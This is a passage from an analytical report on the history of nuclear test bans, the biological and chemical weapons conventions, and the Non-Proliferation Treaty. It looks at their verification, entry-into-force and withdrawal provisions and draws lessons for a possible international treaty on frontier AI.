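Kennedy still had to win over his own military. Kimball and Boese report that the Joint Chiefs gave their support in return for a promise of aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The US Senate then consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19.

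### Where the tests went

The table adds up the yearly figures in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, published by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests, and the American figure includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| State | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
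|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France (outside the treaty) | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China (outside the treaty) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three original parties have not tested in the atmosphere since. From 1945–1963 to 1964–1992, their underground tests rose from 136 to 1,199, and their combined average for all explosions rose from about 31 to about 41 a year. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, because the treaty did not bind either.

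These figures support the view that a narrow ban moves an activity elsewhere, but the evidence is much stronger for the Soviet Union than for the United States. The Soviet Union carried out two underground tests before 1964 and 494 afterwards, which suggests that the treaty changed where it tested. The United States had already carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, when no treaty stopped it from testing in the open air.

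A fully contained underground test releases negligible fallout, according to the United Nations, although some tests vent radioactive debris to the surface. Kimball and Boese credit the treaty with greatly reducing fallout, but add that it also eased public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. In the preamble, the parties promised further negotiations towards ending all tests, but set no date.

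Narrowing the treaty was still the right choice in July 1963. Khrushchev had just ruled out all inspections, and Washington would not accept a complete ban without them, so holding out for one would probably have meant no treaty. The promise to negotiate a ban on underground tests later was weaker, because it had no deadline and the parties had little reason to hurry once the fallout stopped.

### A limit on size

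The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs could easily detect explosions that large. The harder task was to tell 150 kilotons from 200. Seismologists estimate yield with a formula of this kind:

$$m_b = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

Here $m_b$ is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, $Y$ is the yield in kilotons, and $b$ is about 0.75. The value of $a$ depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. If an analyst sets $a$ too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is about 2.5 times too high, and a lawful 150-kiloton test looks like one of 375 kilotons. American analysts faced this problem because the rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. In the 1980s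 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, but some seismologists disputed the accusation on these grounds.

Yield estimates are still uncertain. Fedchenko reports that published magnitudes for North Korea's 2017 test range from 5.7 to 6.3, and yield estimates from 50 kilotons to a megaton.

Both governments said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. By then few tests were left to verify. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

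The delay shows one risk of signing a limit before agreeing how to check it. The cap may well have restrained both sides in the meantime, but it also led to years of accusations that neither could resolve. Better instruments helped end the dispute, as did a Soviet leadership willing to admit foreign scientists, which Khrushchev had refused to do.

### Forty-four names

States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India opposed the text, and the talks ended without agreement in August 1996. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, *30 years later*, 2026).

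The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. They included all five acknowledged nuclear powers and the three "threshold states" of the time, India, Israel and Pakistan. The list was among the most contentious issues in the talks, according to FAS's *Article XIV*. The case for it was strong, because a nuclear power would hesitate to give up testing for good while a rival stayed free to test. But it also gave each of the 44 states a veto over entry into force, including India, which had already rejected the text.

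Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. Nine are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not currently ratifiers.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, mainly over verification and the reliability of the American arsenal, according to The News International. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, report that Russian officials justified the withdrawal by citing America's failure to ratify. The entry-into-force condition made withdrawing easier, because the treaty was not yet in force and Russia lost no inspection rights.

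Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). It did not help meet the condition, because Tonga is not on the list. States that have ratified may hold conferences to encourage the others. CTBTO (2025), the test-ban organisation in Vienna, reports that they had held 14 by September 2025. FAS notes that these conferences cannot waive the condition.

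### A working network without inspectors

The treaty's monitoring network works anyway. The signatories created a preparatory commission to build it before entry into force, and it now has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to CTBTO (2026). They use four methods:

- Seismic stations record waves in the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air.
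- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

Air sampling matters because seismic data can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. After North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2013, air samples contained radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions release. Fedchenko reports that samples showed no such trace after the tests of 2009 and 2016, and that the results in 2017 were ambiguous.

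The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, according to Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, in *Less testing was a choice*. It detected all six North Korean tests. It can also help clear a country of suspicion. When rumours spread in October 2024 that Iran had tested a bomb, data from 25 stations matched earlier earthquakes in the region, Floyd explained in Chaitanya's *Global N-monitoring system transparent*. Russia's 32 facilities still send data to Vienna even though Russia has withdrawn its ratification, Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026.

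A recent dispute shows that the network cannot always settle claims about very small explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. US officials said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the CTBTO said they were far too small for it to judge their cause with confidence. China's ambassador in Vienna cited an earlier statement by Floyd that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). This counts against the accusation but does not rule out an explosion below the network's limit.

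If the treaty were in force, other parties could ask China to explain the events or request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection, which could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty sets no yearly quota like the one that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. For now, inspectors can only practise, as 250 experts did in November 2026 when they searched the Namibian desert for signs of an imaginary test. It was the third such exercise since 2008, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

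### What the strict condition cost

Fedchenko counts ten nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. No signatory has carried out a confirmed test in that time. The treaty can't account for all of this restraint, since Russia and the United States had stopped testing before the negotiations began. But signing probably made it politically harder to start again, and signatories have the usual duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

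That restraint is less secure than a duty under a treaty in force. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume on an "equal basis" with China and Russia, though it was unclear at first whether he meant explosions or missile tests. Russia said it would test only if the United States did first. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, the United States has also said that it is "not currently pursuing" ratification, which does not clearly rule out ratifying later.

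A looser condition for entry into force would have solved only part of the problem. If any 40 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have entered into force long ago, and its parties could request inspections on one another's territory. But they still could not inspect Lop Nor without China's consent. Britain and France, which both ratified in April 1998, might also have hesitated if ratifying had bound them while the United States, Russia and China remained free to test.

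The 1963 treaty also required specific states to ratify before it could enter into force, but only the three that had just agreed on the text. The 1996 treaty required ratification by states with separate quarrels, including India, which had openly refused to join. Floyd has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This could overcome their reluctance to go first, but the treaty would still need six more ratifications.

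## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban without inspectors and a ban with them

Other states can often detect a nuclear test from abroad because it shakes the ground and can release telltale gases, but a laboratory growing anthrax is much harder to detect. In 1972 states banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1993 states banned chemical weapons and created an inspectorate, which has since confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Inspectors helped produce the better outcome, but inspection was also easier to agree on for chemical weapons because of differences between the two kinds of weapon.

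### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else make them. They must destroy any they have.

Article I covers any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, so a vial of anthrax that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory is unlawful in a weapons programme. Because the article doesn't list specific germs, it still applies after fifty years of change in biology, when a fixed list would have gone out of date. The drawback is that anyone checking compliance must judge why a state has the vial.

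A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can consult that party under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation of itself. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

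Britain had proposed a separate biological treaty in the late 1960s, and even its draft relied on investigating complaints. Mulley, a British minister, told Parliament that no advance inspection could guarantee that nobody was making such weapons (Hansard, 1969). The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then proposed its own biological treaty in March 1971. The Soviet draft left out Britain's explicit ban on use and a complaints procedure involving the UN Secretary-General (Hansard, 1971). An analysis published by the Acronym Institute argues that US-Soviet talks that summer removed many of the British text's remaining strong points.

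The United States could accept a weak text because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé argued that refusing to ratify would only deprive the United States of other countries' promise not to make weapons it had already given up. He also warned against treating the convention's limited verifiability as a precedent for cases without such special conditions. Those conditions do not exist for frontier AI, which no leading state has offered to give up.

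### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of its weapons work. By the 1980s the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people, according to estimates that rely partly on defectors. It worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

On 2 April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it because no outsider could visit the site. In the early 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson plotted where the victims had been that day and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

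Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that Russian diplomats nevertheless later returned to the tainted-meat story.

Inspectors might not have proved much. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts denied it. In Iraq, UN inspectors had far stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War and still took four years to get the government to admit making biological agents. Records of Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, helped them get that admission. Inspection can therefore work in biology, but in Iraq it took years of very wide access and evidence from foreign suppliers.

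### The protocol that failed in 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq revived interest in verification. Government experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. In March 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text under which states would declare certain facilities, accept visits to a random selection of them and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

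On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text, "even with changes". Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, set out the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. States could declare only some of them, and inspectors could visit only some of those. If a weapons laboratory is equally likely to be at any relevant facility, the chance of a visit in a given year is

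$$p = d \times v$$

where $d$ is the share of relevant facilities that the state declares and $v$ the share of declared facilities that inspectors visit. With invented values of 5% and 10%, the chance is 0.5%. A careful cheater would use an undeclared site and reduce it to zero.

Mahley added that visits could expose trade secrets and American biodefence work, the most extensive of any country in the talks. A factory's capacity or layout can reveal valuable information to a competitor. He also objected to other delegations' demands to end separate export control arrangements.

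The argument about random visits is persuasive, but less so against investigations of suspected breaches, which could go straight to a suspicious site. The United States also objected that the draft protocol would weaken export controls, but the US General Accounting Office concluded that it would not have, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003). Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

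Observers still disagree about whether the United States destroyed a treaty that was nearly finished. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, report that statements on behalf of more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a deal. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, believes the talks would have failed anyway:

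- Russia wanted threshold quantities of germs below which a facility would count as compliant. A few kilograms can sicken or kill many thousands of people, so this could have sheltered a weapons programme.
- Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, the kind that might have exposed Sverdlovsk.
- Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds.
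- Iran and several other states wanted binding limits on export controls.

Any one of these states could have blocked agreement, because the talks worked by consensus. But states often hold on to such demands until the last week. According to the Acronym Institute, Iran said after the American rejection that it was ready to negotiate on the chairman's text. Washington ended the talks by rejecting the text, but they might well have failed anyway. The delegations then could not agree even on a closing report, because they were divided over whether it should blame the United States.

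### Another attempt in 2026

In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification back on the agenda. By late August 2026 the group had agreed on 93.5% of its draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure makes the result look better than it is, because the draft would only refer verification to another group for discussion. The draft would also set up one body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation and assistance.

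States disagree over whether every verification measure must be legally binding or voluntary ones could help too (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). In August the United States questioned the draft's wording on this point. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the group works by consensus. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

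### Declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, and the treaty took effect the following April. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had not ratified when the 65th state did. The United States ratified just before the treaty took effect, and Russia later in 1997. The convention now has 193 parties, as TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* notes. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

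Like the BWC, the convention defines the weapon by its purpose, so it covers even a newly invented poison if someone intends it as a weapon. It adds three lists, called schedules, to tell governments and inspectors where to look:

- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection.
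- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals that are dangerous or useful for making weapons, but that industry does not produce in very large amounts.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use in large quantities to make plastics.

Parties declare plants that handle these chemicals above set quantities, along with many other large chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague then inspects a selection of them. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, it inspected about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection each year. According to Mahley's statement, this system suits chemistry better than biology because makers of the key ingredients concentrate production in a limited number of plants, and toxic, corrosive materials require recognisable equipment. If inspectors find such a plant undeclared,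 that alone is a reason for suspicion.

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors verified their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The United States and Russia had both missed the final deadline of April 2012 by years. The other parties required closer reporting instead of imposing penalties, which was sensible because both states were still destroying their weapons under observation.

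The parties can also update the schedules without a new round of ratifications. Within two years of the 2018 Novichok poisonings in Britain, they added these nerve agents to Schedule 1. Such technical changes take effect for every party if none objects within a set period. If one does, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to revise a compute threshold.

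### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover declared sites. For everything else, the convention provides challenge inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can demand a short-notice inspection of any location on the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. At least one draft treaty on superintelligence has borrowed challenge inspections.

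The accused state can protect some of its secrets by negotiating over the area that inspectors can enter, covering sensitive equipment and shutting down computers, but it must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. It must let the inspectors into the area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection can then last up to 84 hours. That delay of up to four and a half days could be enough to remove papers or small samples, but probably not to dismantle a factory without leaving traces.

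No party has requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused one another of cheating. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to support it. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser. These risks have grown, because a first request after decades without one would look like a major escalation.

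Governments also have less confrontational options than demanding an inspection. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states sent Russia formal questions under the same article that allows challenge inspections. Russia denied responsibility and sent questions back, and no state went on to request an inspection. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, since a government hiding a weapons plant cannot be sure that its rivals will never use that power. But the deterrent is probably weaker than the treaty's text suggests, and an AI treaty that relied on accusations to start inspections could have the same weakness.

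### Trade with outsiders, and Syria

The convention also restricts trade with non-parties, as the ozone treaties do. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with them, and a ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals followed in 2000. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. These rules gave companies a reason to support the treaty. When the United States was debating whether to join, its chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The trade rules had less influence on governments determined to keep chemical weapons.

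Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only under the threat of force. A sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people and brought the United States close to launching air strikes. Washington and Moscow then agreed a plan under which Syria joined and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council gave inspectors access to any undeclared site that a party to the convention named, unless the OPCW's head considered the request unwarranted. Nobody therefore needed to use the challenge procedure. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

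Syria's declaration was incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigation's mandate, and Russia and China together vetoed sanctions. The treaty's parties then acted without the Council, voting 82 to 24 in 2018 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria and suspending Syria's vote in the organisation in 2021. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in to look for what remained. The OPCW believed more than 100 sites might have been involved in the old programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

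Some enforcement takes place outside the treaty. Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026) reports that the EU freezes the assets of 31 people and six organisations over chemical weapons and has extended the legal basis for these sanctions to 2031. Such sanctions avoid a Russian veto, but they bind only those under EU jurisdiction.

### How far inspection explains the difference

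Inspection is the best explanation for why states could trust that declared chemical weapons were destroyed. Without inspectors at the destruction plants, neither the United States nor Russia would have had much reason to believe the other's figures. The evidence that inspection works is weaker for hidden weapons. Syria kept some chemical weapons despite unusually strong inspections. Britain concluded that Russia was responsible for the 2018 Novichok attack, which came months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile.

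Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and CBW Events gives the BWC a major part of the credit, even though the treaty has no inspectors. States may also have avoided these weapons because they are hard to control, so the treaty's own effect is difficult to isolate.

Timing also makes the comparison unfair. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in the middle of the Cold War, while states concluded the CWC after it had ended. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to cut their chemical stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each. They then missed their deadline for agreeing how to inspect the destruction, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. They therefore wanted fewer chemical weapons before they had agreed how to verify the cuts. Protective suits had made the weapons less useful against a modern army,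 and both sides had nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders evidently still saw military value in biological weapons in the 1970s, perhaps more so once the United States had given them up.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer an explanation based on the technology itself. They examined 24 military technologies and asked two questions about each:

- **Distinguishability:** how easily can an outsider tell military from civilian use? This depends on physical appearance, how developers make the technology, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly a user could convert it from one use to the other.
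- **Integration:** how widely do the armed forces and the civilian economy use it? The wider the use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector could learn.

Long-range missiles in the 1970s were relatively easy to limit because they had few uses and the military ones were easy to tell from civilian ones. A technology that is widely used, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but would lose too much secrecy by allowing them. They place modern biotechnology there and treat the BWC as the only agreement reached in the zone, though a flawed one. They also consider military and civilian chemical technology hard to tell apart, but argue that chemical weapons had a narrow enough military role for states to accept inspections. Companies still pressed for limits on the inspectors to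 protect trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory fits the two treaties fairly well, but integration explains less of the difference between them than the theory suggests. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised units, and both civilian industries as spread throughout the economy. The two fields differ more clearly in their equipment. Mahley pointed out that the key ingredients of chemical weapons come from recognisable plants, whereas Ward notes that the equipment for a devastating biological attack might fit in a single room.

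### What frontier AI shares with each

Frontier AI resembles biotechnology in that a training run for a commercial model can look the same as one for a military model and take place in the same data centre. A compute threshold avoids part of this problem by covering every large run, whatever its purpose. The CWC's schedules similarly require a plant owner to declare large quantities of a listed chemical, even if the plant only makes plastics. The Russian proposal of the 1990s shows the risk of a threshold, because developers could treat any run below it as safe from scrutiny.

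Frontier training is closer in physical scale to making chemical weapons than biological ones, since a large run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. War on the Rocks places frontier computing between missiles and biotechnology for this reason. But a finished model is easier to hide than a chemical stockpile, because its owner can copy it onto a few storage drives. Ward makes a similar point about germs, which a state no longer needs to stockpile because it can grow them from a small culture within days. Inspectors would therefore have their best chance before or during training.

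Vaynman and Volpe are much more pessimistic, and expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument about secrecy is strong, since companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies may all depend on the same chips and methods. But they excluded both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely enhance other weapons, so their cases do not directly test limits on AI chips or training. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what others build, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

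The comparison with AI is least encouraging on military value. The United States gave up biological weapons before the BWC existed, and both superpowers had agreed to cut their chemical stockpiles before states concluded the CWC. Governments expect frontier AI to add to their economic and military power, so a state that suspected cheating would have far more to lose by continuing to comply.

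## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: states that stayed out and a state that left

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, covers inspections in much less detail than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has one article on them and leaves the rest to later agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate in Vienna. The treaty has 191 parties, but four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined, gave notice of withdrawal twice and then built a bomb.

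### The bargain of 1968

The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sorts states by date. A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Their duties differ:

- Nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them.
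- Non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire them, and must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material.
- All parties must help one another to use nuclear energy peacefully, and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The treaty provides for inspections only to check the promise not to acquire weapons. The disarmament promise has no deadline, and New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). States without nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades. They had some leverage at first, because the treaty was to run for 25 years before a conference decided its future, but they gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

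The treaty needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states, and it entered into force in March 1970. France and China stayed out until 1992. If the drafters had required all five nuclear powers to ratify, as the 1996 test ban treaty does, the treaty would have taken effect 22 years later.

Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within a set time, but it says very little about what inspectors may see. The IAEA's board settled that in 1971 with a model agreement that works much like an audit. Operators report how much nuclear material each plant holds, and inspectors check the books with measurements, seals and cameras. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

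$$M = (B + A) - (R + E)$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $A$ the material added, $R$ the material removed, and $E$ the stock that inspectors measure at the end. With perfect measurements and an honest operator, $M$ is zero. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, $M$ could be off by 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb, so it cannot rely on this calculation alone at such a plant.

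The treaty set no penalty for missing the deadline to conclude these agreements. North Korea joined in December 1985, which gave it until mid-1987, but its agreement did not take effect until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

### What the ledger missed

An audit covers only the material a state declares. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors check its declared fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors gained stronger powers and used them to uncover a secret effort to enrich uranium that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no reason to enter.

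Article III of the treaty applies safeguards to "all" material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not the state has declared it, and the model agreement allowed special inspections at other locations. The bigger obstacles were that the IAEA had never used that power to look for a hidden site before 1991 and that its inspectors had few ways of learning where to look.

In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also report on its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but adopting one is voluntary. Iran applied its protocol for two periods without ratifying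 it, and stopped in February 2021.

Amending the NPT could not have made the new rules compulsory within a reasonable time. An amendment needs ratification by a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board, and even then it binds only the states that accept it. But the 1968 text left the details of inspection to separate agreements, which the IAEA could at least improve state by state. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would start with the weakness that Iraq exploited. Its drafters could avoid this by including a right to visit undeclared ones in the first text.

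### Selling to outsiders

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. The test did not violate the NPT because India had never joined it.

Article III placed only a narrow limit on what parties could sell to a state like India. Exporters had to make sure that safeguards covered the material they supplied or that their equipment produced, but they did not have to ask the buyer to open its other facilities to inspectors. A state outside the treaty could therefore run an inspected foreign reactor alongside an uninspected one of its own design.

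Seven supplier states, including France, which was still outside the NPT, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on stricter export terms. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published export guidelines in 1978, but it has no treaty or inspectors and decides by consensus. It did not make safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities a general condition of supply until 1992. By then Pakistan had built an enrichment plant with centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European firms. American officials concluded that China, then outside the treaty, had given Pakistan a weapon design.

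In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition. India promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing, adopt an Additional Protocol, and place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building under safeguards. The other eight stayed outside them. As supporters argued, this put more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than isolation had. But India also obtained foreign fuel and reactors, the main material reward the NPT offers, without giving up its nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for the same terms but did not get them.

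Supplier controls made the three outsiders' programmes slower and more expensive but stopped none of them. The Indian exception suggests that pressure on an outsider lasts only as long as the suppliers want it to, and a large country with a growing market can probably wait until they lift it.

### North Korea's notice

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain the events. Other governments can dispute its reasons, but the treaty gives them no procedure for overruling the decision.

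In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, using a power it had failed to use in Iraq. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it cited a military exercise that it found threatening and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity. The second reason is awkward for anyone drafting a withdrawal clause, because North Korea was treating a check for breaches as grounds for leaving.

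The IAEA board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. According to an account on a United Nations website, the Council voted 13 to none on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, merely to invite North Korea to comply. The other four permanent members had seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China would not agree, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. American diplomats then persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a deal with Washington in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

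That deal broke down in late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the theory that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether this worked:

- **It left at once.** This was North Korea's own position. Article X says nothing about pausing a notice, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties mentions only revoking one.
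- **It left in April 2003.** A paper published by NYCLA, a New York lawyers' association, argues that the withdrawal took effect three months after the 2003 notice, since there was no sign that any party had used the Vienna Convention's procedure for objecting.
- **It never validly left.** The United States and some other parties still regard North Korea as violating the treaty, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

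The second view seems the best reading of the text, because treating a suspended notice as nearly complete would let a state indefinitely keep the option of leaving on one day's notice. But no body with authority over the parties settled the question. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, the treaty's three depositary governments issued no statement accepting North Korea's theory. When the parties met that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to rule on its membership.

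The Acronym Institute reports that in April 2003 China and Russia blocked even a Security Council statement. According to another of its analyses, the NPT's parties had no mechanism or authority of their own to respond at the time. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and tightened them after a second test in 2009. By then the three months that Article X provides for a response had long passed. The treaty also did not require North Korea to give up equipment or material it had acquired while it was a party.

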